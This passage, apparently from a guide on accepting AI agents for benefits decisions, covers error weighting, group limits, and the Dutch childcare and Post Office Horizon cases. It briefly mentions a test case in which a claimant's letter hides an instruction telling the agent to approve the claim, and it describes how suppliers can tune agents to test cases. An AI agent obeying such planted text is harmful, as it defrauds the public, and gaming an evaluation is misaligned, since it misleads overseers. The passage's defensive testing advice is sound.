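Magesh and colleagues worked with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department to test an AI tool for unemployment insurance. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The tool suggested topics and then drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit. Claims data could not leave the state's computing environment, so the team trained small Llama 3 models to run there. Today's best models are far stronger, so the trial is more useful for learning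 how to make comparisons than for judging what AI can do.

The team sampled 200 old claims in which the worker had resigned. It randomly assigned each claim to four of eight adjudicators, none of whom had handled any of the claims before. Two worked on the claim with the tool and two without, and each adjudicator switched between the two conditions from week to week. They produced 788 draft questionnaires. Six quality reviewers and managers then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing where either came from. Some pairs included the questionnaire the department had sent at the time, or one the model had written without human editing.

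| Comparison | Pairs | Result | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone against historical work | 90 | Model preferred 54%, historical 31% | 0.1 |
| Unaided trial staff against historical work | 105 | Trial staff preferred 56%, historical 26% | 0.001 |
| Trial staff with the tool against trial staff without it | 750 | No clear difference | 0.37 |
| Trial staff with the tool against model alone | 202 | Staff with the tool strongly preferred | under 0.001 |

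p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the reviewers had no real preference. The model's lead over the historical work does not meet the usual cut-off of 0.05, so it is suggestive but not established, although the paper's discussion calls it significant.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adjudicators who used it asked slightly more questions (4.3 instead of 3.8). All eight rated it useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, though only half thought it saved time. Anyone relying on a satisfaction survey would therefore have recommended a tool that made no measurable difference to average speed or quality.

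Adjudicators without the tool beat Colorado's old files by just as much as the model did. If Colorado had compared the model only with those files, 54% against 31% would have looked like a good reason to adopt it. Magesh and colleagues offer several possible explanations for how well the adjudicators did without the tool. The department had picked the participants, who may have been better than average. They faced no backlog and saw the relevant information on one screen. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial.

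An office considering an agent needs to compare it with both closed cases and a group of staff working on the same cases as the agent at the same time. Closed cases show what claimants get now, when staff work under ordinary pressure. That comparison is partly fair because an agent doesn't get tired when a backlog builds up. The staff group shows how much of any improvement comes from the agent. If the group does as well as the agent, a better screen or a smaller caseload might achieve the same improvement.

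In the trial, the tool may also have helped weaker adjudicators. Two participants said it often helped them find topics they would otherwise have missed. Reviewers clearly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it, and the gap between them and their colleagues disappeared. This could be valuable in an office with one very inaccurate caseworker, but the evidence comes from only two people. The trial also did not measure whether claims were decided correctly. A better questionnaire probably leads to better decisions, but an office would have to follow the cases to the end to know.

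### Is "at least as good as staff" good enough?

Coglianese and Lai argue that an AI tool should be judged by whether it does better than people at a specific task. People tire, forget and favour information that fits what they already believe, so requiring the tool to be perfect holds it to a standard that no office meets. If the invented office's staff wrongly refuse 3% of eligible people and an agent would wrongly refuse 2%, then 800 more people miss out on their benefit for each year that the office delays using the agent.

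This is a strong argument against rejecting an agent merely because it makes mistakes. It works less well as a complete test, partly because two decision-makers with the same error rate can distribute their errors very differently. Suppose the same 80,000 eligible people renew a benefit every year. If staff wrongly refuse a random 3% each year, they will refuse nearly 7,000 people at least once over three years, but only about two people all three times. An agent that misreads one employer's payslips could have the same 3% error rate but refuse the same 2,400 people every year. Fewer people would lose their benefit, but they would lose it every year, and reapplying wouldn't help if the same agent decided.

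Real cases fall between these extremes. Staff who follow the same bad guidance make the same mistake repeatedly, and an agent's decisions can vary from run to run. Coglianese and Lai also point out that fixing a shared algorithm may be easier than retraining a large workforce. Once the office finds the payslip problem, it can correct all 2,400 cases together. Until then, identical errors do more lasting damage to each person they affect. The office should therefore compare staff with the agent both overall and within groups of similar cases, such as people with the same employer or the same kind of evidence.

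The comparison with staff also fails where staff perform badly. An agent that got 17% of food-aid refusals wrong would match the national error rate for 2023. Magesh and colleagues cite error rates of 20–40% in the Labor Department's workers' compensation system, though the underlying report dates from 2008. Allowing agents the same error rates would automate poor performance and might make it look acceptable.

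An absolute limit prevents that, but it can also rule out an agent that makes fewer errors than staff. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 17% of eligible people, an agent wrongly refuses 10%, and the office's limit is 5%. If the office rejects the agent, staff will go on wrongly refusing 17%. Before it tests anything, the office should find out whether training or more time would bring staff below 10%, since the agent would then have no advantage. If not, a temporary limit is probably better. The office could accept up to 10% for one year, set in writing the date when the limit falls to 5%, and hold staff to the same timetable.

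## Turning consequences into numerical limits

The hypothetical office now knows that its staff wrongly refuse 3% of eligible people and wrongly approve 8% of ineligible ones. Whether it should tolerate those rates from an agent depends on how each kind of error affects people. The office lists who each kind hurts, weights each kind by its harm, multiplies the weights by the number of cases, and then sets a limit for each kind.

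### Who each error hurts

| Error | Who loses | For how long | Can the office undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | An eligible household | Until an appeal succeeds or the next renewal | It can repay the money but not reverse an eviction |
| Wrongful approval | The public budget, and the recipient if the office later reclaims the money | Until someone notices | Partly, though reclaiming may cause hardship |
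| Wrongful demand for repayment | A household that owes nothing | Often years | It can refund the money but not the years in debt |
| Approval three weeks late | An eligible household | Three weeks | Mostly, unless the household missed its rent |

Money is a starting point for the weights. Suppose the benefit is worth $400 a month and each renewal lasts a year, so a wrongful approval costs the office $4,800. Suppose also that 10% of wrongly refused people appeal and start receiving the benefit after three months, while the other 90% go without it all year. The average wrongly refused person then loses 11.1 months of benefit, or $4,440. In dollars alone, the two errors are about equally bad.

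Few people would accept that as the final answer. For the household, $400 a month may be most of the rent, while the cost of a wrongful approval is spread over every taxpayer. The office has to decide how much more a dollar matters to the household, and more data won't settle that. A note from VU Amsterdam likewise says that choosing acceptable error rates involves value judgments with ethical consequences for citizens. Suppose the office decides that one wrongful refusal is as bad as five wrongful approvals.

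### Adding up the harm

Write $N$ for the number of cases, $C_R$ for the harm of one wrongful refusal and $C_A$ for the harm of one wrongful approval. As before, $p$ is the eligible share of applicants, and $r$ and $a$ are the wrongful refusal and wrongful approval rates. The expected harm is

$$H = N\,\big[\,p\,r\,C_R + (1-p)\,a\,C_A\,\big]$$

Each additional type of error, such as lateness, adds a term to the sum. The sum excludes errors with a zero limit, because otherwise sending enough letters on time could offset an unlawful seizure.

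Suppose a supplier offers an agent that wrongly refuses 2,800 eligible people a year and wrongly approves 200 ineligible ones. It makes 3,000 mistakes in 100,000 cases, an error rate of 3%, compared with 4% for staff. Set the harm of a wrongful approval at 1 and call the harm of a wrongful refusal $w$. The agent's harm is then $2{,}800w + 200$ and the staff's is $2{,}400w + 1{,}600$. The agent does more harm when

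$$2{,}800w + 200 > 2{,}400w + 1{,}600$$

$$400w > 1{,}400$$

$$w > 3.5$$

| Weight of a wrongful refusal | Harm from staff | Harm from agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 3.5 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 13,600 | 14,200 |
| 10 | 25,600 | 28,200 |

The agent prevents 1,400 wrongful approvals but wrongly refuses 400 more people, so it prevents 3.5 wrongful approvals for each extra wrongful refusal. The office counts a wrongful refusal as 5 times as bad as a wrongful approval, so by that weight the agent does more harm overall, even though it makes a quarter fewer mistakes. To reach this conclusion, the office only needs to be confident that the weight is above 3.5.

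The same two costs also determine how sure an agent should be before it refuses someone. If the probability that a person is eligible is $q$, refusing has an expected harm of $q\,C_R$ and approving has an expected harm of $(1-q)\,C_A$. Refusing does less harm only when

$$q < \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_R} = \frac{1}{1+w}$$

If wrongly refusing someone is as bad as wrongly approving them, the agent should refuse only if it is at least 50% sure that the person is ineligible. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad, it should refuse only if it is at least 83% sure. These thresholds work only if the agent's probabilities are accurate, and any legal standard of proof takes priority over them.

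Coglianese and Lai point out that machine-learning systems need their goals and trade-offs stated in precise mathematical form. It is easy to skip this step with a language-model agent, because the agent will run without it. If the agent is told only to "refuse doubtful claims," the model's behavior in effect sets the threshold.

### A limit for each kind of error

If the office required only that the agent's weighted harm stay below the staff's 13,600, an agent with 200 wrongful approvals could wrongly refuse up to 2,680 people, 280 more than staff do. Those 280 people would gain nothing from the money saved through fewer wrongful approvals.

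The office therefore sets separate limits. For wrongful refusals it chooses 2%, or 1,600 people a year, because nine of its ten caseworkers already achieve that. For wrongful approvals it keeps the staff's rate of 8%, also 1,600 people a year. An agent that only just met both limits would cause a weighted harm of 9,600, 29% less than the staff's.

The office should check these limits against the weights. The lenient agent described earlier wrongly refuses 800 people and wrongly approves 3,200. With a weight of 5 on wrongful refusals, its harm is 7,200, about half the staff's, yet the agent fails the 8% limit. The office may have a good reason to reject it, such as a budget that cannot cover another $7.7 million a year in wrongful payments. Otherwise, the 8% limit is inconsistent with the weight of 5, and the office should change one of them.

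### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The weights also depend on what the office does to people after it finds an error. In the Netherlands, the tax administration left parents with ruinous debts over small mistakes.

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of parents' childcare costs. About 583,000 households receive it, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the national data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax administration's benefits department pays in advance and checks later. Until 2011, the check sometimes came as much as five years later.

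*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' report of a parliamentary inquiry, traced the system's harshness to a series of choices. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a clause allowing exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet declined, in effect because it wanted the department to run like a machine. In 2009 the department asked the government's lawyer whether it could cancel the entire benefit of a parent who had not paid their own share of the childcare bill. The lawyer called this "arguable" but also saw room for a smaller reduction, and advised judging each case on its merits. The department chose full cancellation, and the Council of State let it stand. The department then also cancelled entire benefits over administrative errors such as a missing signature.

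Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 90%, or €10,800, and she owes the remaining €1,200 but pays only €900. If the department recalculated her benefit from the €11,700 actually paid, she would have to return €270. Under the "all or nothing" approach, she would have to return the full €10,800, which had already gone to the childcare provider. Parents with the lowest incomes generally received the largest benefits, so they faced the largest demands.

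After news broke in 2013 that a Bulgarian gang had claimed Dutch benefits using fake addresses, the government became much tougher on fraud. The department received €25 million for extra checks, but had to recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect benefit awards. A second inquiry, reported in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that such arrangements gave agencies an incentive to look for fraud even where there was none.

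A new anti-fraud team investigated childcare providers suspected of organising fraud. The department then stopped the benefits of whole groups of the providers' customers without first examining each family. Senior officials called this the "80% wrong/20% correct" approach, although they had no data to support the ratio. In 2015 they noted that they should raise the effect on the innocent 20% with politicians, but the item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. In one case, CAF 11, the department pursued the parents even after investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the provider.

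Parents who could not repay could ask for a plan based on their income, unless the department judged that they had shown malice or gross negligence. It applied that label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. They had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments and could lose their cars or homes if they failed. A later random check found the label unjustified in 94% of cases. Like the 44% figure for American food-aid refusals, the 94% figure includes procedural faults. In some cases there was no clear evidence, and in others the department had not recorded its reasons or explained them to the parents.

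From 2013, the department also used a self-learning risk model that scored each month's applications on dozens of indicators, and staff checked the 100 with the highest scores, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). From at least March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Combined with other indicators, being non-Dutch could raise the score. Eligibility depended on lawful residence, so an indicator based on residence status would have been more accurate and less intrusive.

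Staff also searched by nationality when they looked for organised fraud. In 2014 they pulled data on every Ghanaian national who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, including 6,074 childcare benefit applicants. The tax administration told the data protection authority in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, but conceded in 2019 that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. The authority found both uses discriminatory and fined the finance minister, who was legally responsible, €2.75 million for these and for keeping data on dual nationality. It imposed a further fine of €3.7 million in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022). The Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that this fine was for a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people.

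The model probably did not cause most of the scandal's harm, though it is often the part people remember best. The group stops and the all-or-nothing reclaims affected far more people. At 100 a month, the model would have sent staff about 3,100 applications in the 31 months from March 2016, and some of those must have passed the check.

The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the CAF 11 families in 2017. The Council of State abandoned its support for all-or-nothing reclaims in October 2019, and the cabinet ended them that December. The court apologised to parents in 2021. The second inquiry faulted it for approving the reclaims even after their consequences were known, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

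The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400, for a total of nearly €1.8 billion. About a third of these parents (14,740) received nothing after a quick first check and were recognised only after a fuller assessment. The count may include people who were not wronged. The ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledges that a recent court ruling and press reports of possible overcompensation have raised questions.

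In the mother's example, the all-or-nothing rule made the same mistake 40 times as expensive. An error limit that is reasonable for €270 demands would be far too loose for €10,800 ones. An office can therefore reduce harm by limiting the harm from each error as well as by making fewer errors. For instance, it could reclaim only the disputed amount or keep paying until an appeal is over.

### Limits for groups

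An agent can meet the 2% limit on average and still fail a particular group badly. Suppose 72,000 of the invented office's eligible applicants have ordinary payslips and 8,000 have irregular earnings or foreign documents:

| Eligible applicants | Number | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payslips | 72,000 | 720 | 1% |
| Irregular earnings or foreign documents | 8,000 | 880 | 11% |
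| All | 80,000 | 1,600 | 2% |

The office could add a rule that no group's wrongful refusal rate may exceed 3%, the staff's current average. This agent would then fail. Unlike a rule requiring equal rates for all groups, this ceiling can't be met by treating the other group worse. An agent could satisfy an equal-rates rule by wrongly refusing 11% of everybody.

The groups should include those that discrimination law protects and those with unusual kinds of evidence. Deleting nationality from the files is not enough because, as Coglianese and Lai note, an algorithm can pick up the same pattern from other data. In benefit files, the language of a document or the name of an employer might reveal it. To measure the rates, the office may need to know who belongs to which group. The Dutch case is a good reason to keep that information away from the agent and the staff who decide cases.

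The office should also compare burdens other than refusals. The Dutch nationality indicator affected who faced a manual check, although the staff member who did the check still made the decision. If an agent asks one group for extra documents twice as often as others, some people in that group may give up, so the office should set a group limit for these requests too.

### Capping the number of people affected

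An error rate alone doesn't show how many people are affected. At 2%, an office with 80,000 eligible applicants wrongly refuses 1,600 people, while a national agency with 8 million wrongly refuses 160,000. The rate also gives little indication of how fast a repeated mistake, like Robodebt's, can spread.

Suppose a payroll company changes the layout of its payslips, and the agent starts refusing everyone who sends one. The office handles renewals from about 1,540 eligible people a week, and 10% of them send payslips from this company, so the agent wrongly refuses 154 of them a week. If staff take six weeks to notice, about 920 people lose their benefit. That is only 1.15% of the year's eligible applicants, so the agent could still finish the year within its 2% limit.

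The office therefore needs a cap on the number of people whom any single fault may affect. The number affected is

$$\text{people affected} = \text{eligible cases per week} \times \text{share with the fault} \times \text{weeks until the office stops it}$$

The office can base the cap on how many cases it could put right quickly. If staff can reopen 75 cases a week and the office wants to repair any fault within four weeks, the cap is 300. The payslip fault would affect 300 people in just under two weeks, so the office has to be able to detect and stop it by then. If it can't, it could limit how many refusals the agent may issue each week, or delay their effect. The Dutch government had no such cap, and at the end of 2025 it still had about 8,700 unresolved objections to its redress decisions.

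Adding a second agent as a checker may help less than expected. If the first agent wrongly refuses 2% and the checker misses one error in ten, multiplying the two gives 0.2%, or 160 people. That calculation assumes the checker's mistakes are independent of the first agent's. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If both agents misread the new payslips, the checker will approve all 154 wrongful refusals a week.

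### The balancing test in American law

American constitutional law has its own way of weighing these interests. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped a man's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that it did not have to, and set out three factors for deciding how much procedure a person is due:

1. The private interest at stake, such as how badly someone needs the benefit.
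2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive people of it, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

An office can put numbers on these factors, although courts do not. The supplier's agent would issue 22,600 refusals a year, 2,800 of them wrong. Suppose a staff check of every refusal costs $40 and catches half of the wrong ones. The check is clearly worth having, because the office would spend $904,000 to protect 1,400 people, or about $650 each, when each stands to lose $4,440 on average.

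Coglianese and Lai think automated decisions would pass this test "quite easily" if they reduced errors and cost less. They also suggest that due process might one day require algorithms. Their view seems right for an agent that makes fewer errors of every kind, but the second factor concerns wrongful deprivation. The supplier's agent cuts total errors from 4% to 3% but raises from 3% to 3.5% the chance that an eligible person loses the benefit. The agent is therefore worse than staff on that factor, and its supplier could not rely on the overall figure.

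The test also supports different limits for different decisions. Coglianese and Lai suggest that a postal service might accept a few more sorting mistakes in return for much lower costs, but that the same trade would be harder to justify when looking for safety risks on oil rigs. A decision about a benefit that pays most of someone's rent is closer to the oil rig case.

### Does a limit license injustice?

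A limit of 2% means the office goes ahead knowing it may wrongly refuse 1,600 people, each of whom has a legal right to the money. A woman who loses her home is not treated any more fairly because 78,400 others got the right answer, and she never agreed to take that risk on their behalf. Managers may also come to treat 2% as an allowance and stop looking for errors once they are below it.

The usual reply is that every office already tolerates some errors, whether or not it has written down how many. The invented office was wrongly refusing 2,400 people a year before anyone proposed a limit. The Dutch officials assumed that one in five of the parents they pursued had done nothing wrong, and carried on. Because they never submitted this figure to ministers as a limit to approve, nobody had to defend it in parliament or check whether the true figure was higher. Claimants and courts can at least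 challenge a published limit.

This reply shows that leaving the number unstated protects nobody, but not that any particular number is fair to the people who fall within it. The weights cannot show that either, because they set one person's loss against other people's gains. An office can restrict the limit to deciding whether the agent may operate, and should never treat it as an answer to an individual claim. If the office discovers that it wrongly refused someone, it owes that person a correction and back payment, even in a year when its wrongful refusal rate is 0.5%.

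## Writing the acceptance test and choosing its cases

The invented office has set limits of 2% on wrongful refusals overall, 3% on wrongful refusals in any group, and 8% on wrongful approvals. It now needs an acceptance test to decide whether a particular agent may go into use. Software buyers have run such tests for decades, and most of their methods still work for agents. Finding suitable cases and deciding the right answers takes more effort.

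### Borrowing from software testing

Professional syllabuses, such as the International Software Testing Qualifications Board's, treat acceptance testing as separate from the supplier's checks. The supplier looks for faults in what it built, while the buyer checks whether the system is fit for the work. User acceptance testing checks whether people can do their jobs with the system. Operational acceptance testing checks whether the organisation can run it, including backups, security and recovery after a failure.

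Every criterion in the test should trace back to a requirement, and every requirement should have at least one criterion. For the invented office, part of the list might look like this:

| Requirement | Criterion | Cases that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people keep their benefit | At most 2% wrongful refusals, and 3% in any group | Random sample, plus extra cases from small groups |
| Refusal letters give the true reason | No false reason in any letter | Every refusal in the test |
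| The agent contacts only the claimant | No message to anyone else | Files that contain an employer's address |
| Staff can take over | Staff resume all open cases within one working day | A rehearsed suspension |

The first three belong to user acceptance and the last to operational acceptance.

Entry conditions must be met before the test starts. Here, a lawyer must have approved the instructions, reviewers must have settled the reference answers, and the supplier must have frozen the agent's version. Exit conditions determine when the test is over, for instance when the agent has decided every case and reviewers have looked at every disagreement. Putting both in writing prevents anyone from ending the test when the results look best.

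Testers also grade each defect by severity, as the office does with its four levels. After a fix, they repeat earlier tests, called regression tests, to check that the fix hasn't broken something that used to work.

### When the same file can come out two ways

Acceptance criteria for an agent have to be rates measured over many cases and repeated runs. A conventional test compares the output with one expected result, but an agent might approve a file on Monday and refuse the same file on Tuesday, so one correct answer proves little.

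*Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) proposes starting from "acceptance contracts", which state what the system must and must not do, how the team will measure both, and who is responsible for the remaining risk. The team first writes tests that the current system fails, then changes the instructions, tools or model until the system passes with enough statistical confidence. Every failure in live use becomes a permanent regression test. Liang would also require a written justification for any change to a threshold, because loosening a limit can matter as much as changing the model. The proposal is sensible, but Liang only outlines an experiment to test whether it produces better systems.

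There is some evidence from practice. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, ran a release test 38 times over four weeks on a marketing assistant made up of several agents. The test had five thresholds:

- success on at least 80% of tasks
- context kept in at least 90% of multi-step research conversations
- a pass on at least 95% of safety checks
- evidence cited in at least 80% of the answers that needed it
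- a reply within 15 seconds in 95% of cases

A version that met all five thresholds went forward. If any measure fell below 70% of its threshold, the version went back. Anything in between waited for engineers to review it. Two versions went back, and both would have passed without the evidence measure, which supports setting a separate limit for each kind of error.

A benefits office shouldn't copy the thresholds themselves. Maiorano set the one for task success well below the 92–95% that the assistant already achieved. That is reasonable for catching a broken version, but it doesn't show how much failure users can tolerate. The middle verdict also covers too wide a range, because it extends down to 70% of the target. The office wants correct decisions for 98% of eligible people, and 70% of that is 68.6%. An agent that wrongly refused 31% of eligible people would therefore only be held for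 review, and someone under pressure could approve it.

### How the Post Office accepted Horizon

In 1999 the UK Post Office had severity grades, written criteria, a live trial and eventually a numerical limit for Horizon, its new branch accounting system. It accepted the system even though a fault it had rated as high severity was still open.

ICL Pathway, a subsidiary of the Fujitsu-owned computer company ICL, built Horizon for about 18,500 branches. Most were run by subpostmasters, whom the Post Office held responsible for missing money. ICL Pathway's *Acceptance Criteria Within Schedule C3 Acceptance Specification* (1998) set out the criteria before the trial. Testers recorded each fault as a numbered "acceptance incident". Incident 218, about poor training, cited criterion 534/1, which required the training to take account of users' experience. Post Office Counters' *Collection of Acceptance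 Incident Forms for various incidents* (1999) includes incident 211, from April 1999, in which a branch's total receipts did not match its total payments. Staff first blamed the move from the old system, but then reproduced the fault in a later week.

In August the Post Office and ICL Pathway disagreed about severity. Baines (1999), of the Post Office's commercial team, listed four disputed incidents that the Post Office rated as high. They concerned training, freezing screens, unreliable scanning and, in incident 376, the accounts. Horizon sent the Post Office each branch's individual transactions and a weekly summary called the cash account. The transactions should have added up to the summary, but sometimes they didn't. If the summary showed receipts of £10,000 and the transactions came to £9,940, at least one of the two totals was wrong.

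Reid (2023) told the public inquiry in *Second Witness Statement of Ruth Reid* that the error rate in August was 1.2% and that everyone agreed to decline acceptance. Reid represented several Post Office departments in the talks. A working party from those departments then arrived at a limit of 0.6%. Reid said the working party had estimated the cost of investigating the errors that would remain, and that about 700 people in Chesterfield already did that kind of work. Reid was asked how many branches the discrepancies had affected that summer, but did not know.

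If each of the 18,527 planned branches produces one cash account a week, a 0.6% limit allows about 111 faulty accounts a week, or 5,800 a year. The costing Reid describes includes the Post Office's work in correcting them, but doesn't seem to include the consequences for subpostmasters of errors that went uncorrected.

On 24 September, Post Office Counters and ICL Pathway signed the *Annex to Second Supplement Agreement* (1999). They agreed to treat acceptance as achieved, and national rollout went ahead with 13 incidents still open, including 211 and 376. An independent expert had recommended conditional acceptance. Reid would have preferred ICL Pathway to install a new accounting control first, but came to see no particular risk in the plan. In addition, £10 million of ICL Pathway's first payment would be delayed if Horizon was in fewer than 1,800 branches by mid-November.

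The conditions were fairly good. Between 3 October and 14 November, no more than 0.6% of cash accounts could contain a discrepancy. No discrepancy could come from a cause that ICL Pathway had already reported as fixed, which was effectively a regression test. ICL Pathway also had to analyse each new cause within ten days. But if it missed a condition, the Post Office gained only the right to postpone the next stage of rollout, due to start on 24 January 2000.

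The rule for closing incident 376 was weaker because it allowed discrepancies to continue. The Post Office would close the incident after four weeks in which ICL Pathway's new control caught every discrepancy that the Post Office's own check found.

In their *Third Supplemental Agreement* (2000), Post Office Counters and ICL Pathway acknowledged that ICL Pathway had missed at least one of the November conditions, but did not specify which. The Post Office agreed not to suspend the rollout. The parties also changed how they would apply the 0.6% limit in its second round, due by 14 January. They moved the start of the measuring period from 3 October to 2 December and excluded several kinds of discrepancy, including those that new controls would have prevented if they had been in place. They signed the agreement on 19 January, after the deadline.

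The parties redefined the measure after the deadline, so a pass no longer showed that Horizon had met the limit they first agreed. Reid believes, perhaps rightly, that the rate must have fallen to 0.6% or less and that the exclusions covered errors ICL Pathway had not caused, such as wrong entries by branch staff.

A more serious flaw was that the measure could not detect an error that appeared in both sets of data. If Horizon recorded one sale twice in both, the two would agree and the branch's account would still be wrong. The comparison tested whether two outputs of the same system were consistent, so meeting the 0.6% limit did not show that either output matched what had happened at the counter.

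ICL Pathway's staff criticised the quality of the counter software in a 1998 report and a 1999 audit. Reid saw neither at the time. An office buying an agent can require the supplier to hand over its internal defect reports before the acceptance test begins.

Subpostmasters in the live trial had warned that "a tragedy was not far away", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office warned of Horizon software induced tragedy in 1999*. Over the next 15 years the Post Office blamed hundreds of subpostmasters for shortfalls that computer errors had caused. It prosecuted many of them, and some went to prison. It is unclear how many of those shortfalls had the same causes as incident 376. In 2019 the High Court found that the system had not worked properly. In a survey for the inquiry, 57% of current subpostmasters still reported unexplained shortfalls, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office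 scandal*.

The invented office therefore writes into its test that an agent fails if it misses any limit, and that nobody may change a limit, a measuring period or an exclusion once the test has begun. If the office later decides a limit was wrong, it can set a new one and run the test again on fresh cases.

### Drawing the cases

The core of the test is a random sample of recent renewals, because only that shows how the agent would do on the office's ordinary work. The sample has to be large enough that luck rarely decides the result. *Suspension of Rollout* (Blewett, 2000) includes draft terms, returned by ICL Pathway's solicitors, for sampling Horizon help-desk calls. They called for samples large enough that, in the long run, no more than 5% of "fail" verdicts and 10% of "pass" verdicts would be wrong.

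A random sample contains few unusual cases. In a sample of 1,000 renewals, about 800 come from eligible people, and only 80 of those have irregular earnings or foreign documents. If 800 of the office's 80,000 eligible applicants are facing eviction, the sample will contain about eight of them. The office therefore draws extra files from groups that are small or would suffer most from an error. It selects them by something visible in the file, such as an eviction notice, because nobody knows who is eligible until reviewers have decided the case.

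The extra files distort the overall rate, so the office has to reweight, as it did with its sample of staff decisions. If $W_g$ is group $g$'s share of all eligible applicants, and the agent wrongly refuses $x_g$ of the $n_g$ eligible people tested from that group, then

$$\text{wrongful refusal rate} = \sum_g W_g\,\frac{x_g}{n_g}$$

Suppose an agent produces these results:

| Eligible applicants | In a year | Tested | Wrongly refused | Rate | Estimated for the year |
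|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payslips | 71,200 | 600 | 6 | 1% | 712 |
| Irregular earnings or foreign documents | 8,000 | 300 | 21 | 7% | 560 |
| Facing eviction | 800 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 8 |
| All | 80,000 | 1,100 | 29 | | 1,280 |

The raw error rate is 29 out of 1,100, or 2.6%, which would fail the 2% limit. After reweighting, it is 1,280 out of 80,000, or 1.6%, which passes. The agent still fails the test because the second group's error rate is 7%, over the 3% limit for groups. The supplier now knows what to fix, which it would not have learned from the 2.6%.

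The sample needs enough ineligible people too, or the office can't measure wrongful approvals. It also needs files with missing facts, so that an agent gets credit for asking about them instead of guessing.

Some important situations may not appear in last year's files, such as a claimant uploading a letter with a hidden instruction for the agent to approve the case. Staff can write such cases, but they should report the results separately, because an invented case has no share of the real caseload and therefore no weight in the formula.

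### Sealed cases and new rules

If the supplier has seen the test cases, it can tune the agent to them, deliberately or not, and the score will overstate how well the agent handles new cases. The office therefore divides its cases into an open set, which the supplier may practise on, and a sealed set, which the supplier never sees and which decides the result. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues take a similar precaution in *SNAP scenarios*. They hold back 270 of their food-aid questions and release them only on a separate request, in case models have already learned the public ones.

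The agent has to read the sealed cases, so if it runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier could keep a copy of every file. The office can run the agent on its own systems, forbid copying in the contract, or retire the cases after one use. After a failed test, the office should describe the type of fault to the supplier but keep the files private. Any file it does hand over moves to the open set, where it can serve as a regression test, and a new file replaces it in the sealed set.

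The office should also limit the number of attempts. Suppose an agent that is slightly too inaccurate has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the supplier can take the test five times, each time on fresh cases and without improving the agent, the chance of at least one pass is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. If the office reuses the same sealed cases instead, the supplier can learn from each result which changes raised the score.

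A rule change makes some reference answers wrong. Each case should list the date and the version of the rules that its answer assumes. Suppose the office raises its savings limit from $3,000 to $5,000 for renewals due on or after 1 July. Reviewers can decide most old files again under the new limit. They should also add pairs of cases near the change, such as two people with $4,000 in savings, one whose renewal was due on 30 June and one whose renewal was due on 1 July. An agent that has learned the new limit but not its start date will get the 30 June case wrong.

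### Making the reference answers

The office has years of decided cases, and it is tempting to count the agent as right whenever it agrees with them. But staff wrongly refuse 3% of eligible people and wrongly approve 8% of ineligible ones. A perfect agent, scored against those decisions over a full year, would do badly:

| | Staff had approved | Staff had refused |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect agent approves | 77,600 | 2,400 |
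| Perfect agent refuses | 1,600 | 18,400 |
| Apparent error rate | 2.02% "wrongful refusals" | 11.5% "wrongful approvals" |

It would fail both limits without making a single mistake. An agent that copied every staff error would score 100%.

Reference answers have to come from people who decide the cases afresh. Two reviewers do this separately, as they did when the office measured its staff. A test needs more than the outcome, however. For each case the reviewers also write down:

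- the amount, or the range of defensible decisions
- the legal provision and the facts that decide the case
- the evidence the agent must obtain
- any action it must not take
- how severe each likely error would be

Reviewers need practice before they start. Liang recommends written marking instructions with examples, a procedure for disagreements, and regular checks in which two people independently mark the same item. Even simple-sounding questions need these steps. When Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed agent benchmarks, two of them read and classified each of 54 papers. On a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement, they reached 73% on whether a benchmark was realistic but only 48% on whether it measured fairness. They revised their definitions over three rounds.

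Some reference answers will still be wrong. When the agent disagrees with one, reviewers should recheck the case without knowing which answer came from the agent, as in the Colorado trial's blind comparisons. If they recheck only the disagreements, they will correct reference answers that counted against the agent but miss cases where the agent and the reviewers made the same mistake. This would make the agent's measured error rate too low, so they should also recheck a random sample of the agreements.

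If two reviewers each spend 45 minutes on each of 2,000 cases, the review takes 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of one person's working time. But the office can reuse their answers to assess its staff, compare rival suppliers and run later regression tests.

### Why a public benchmark is no substitute

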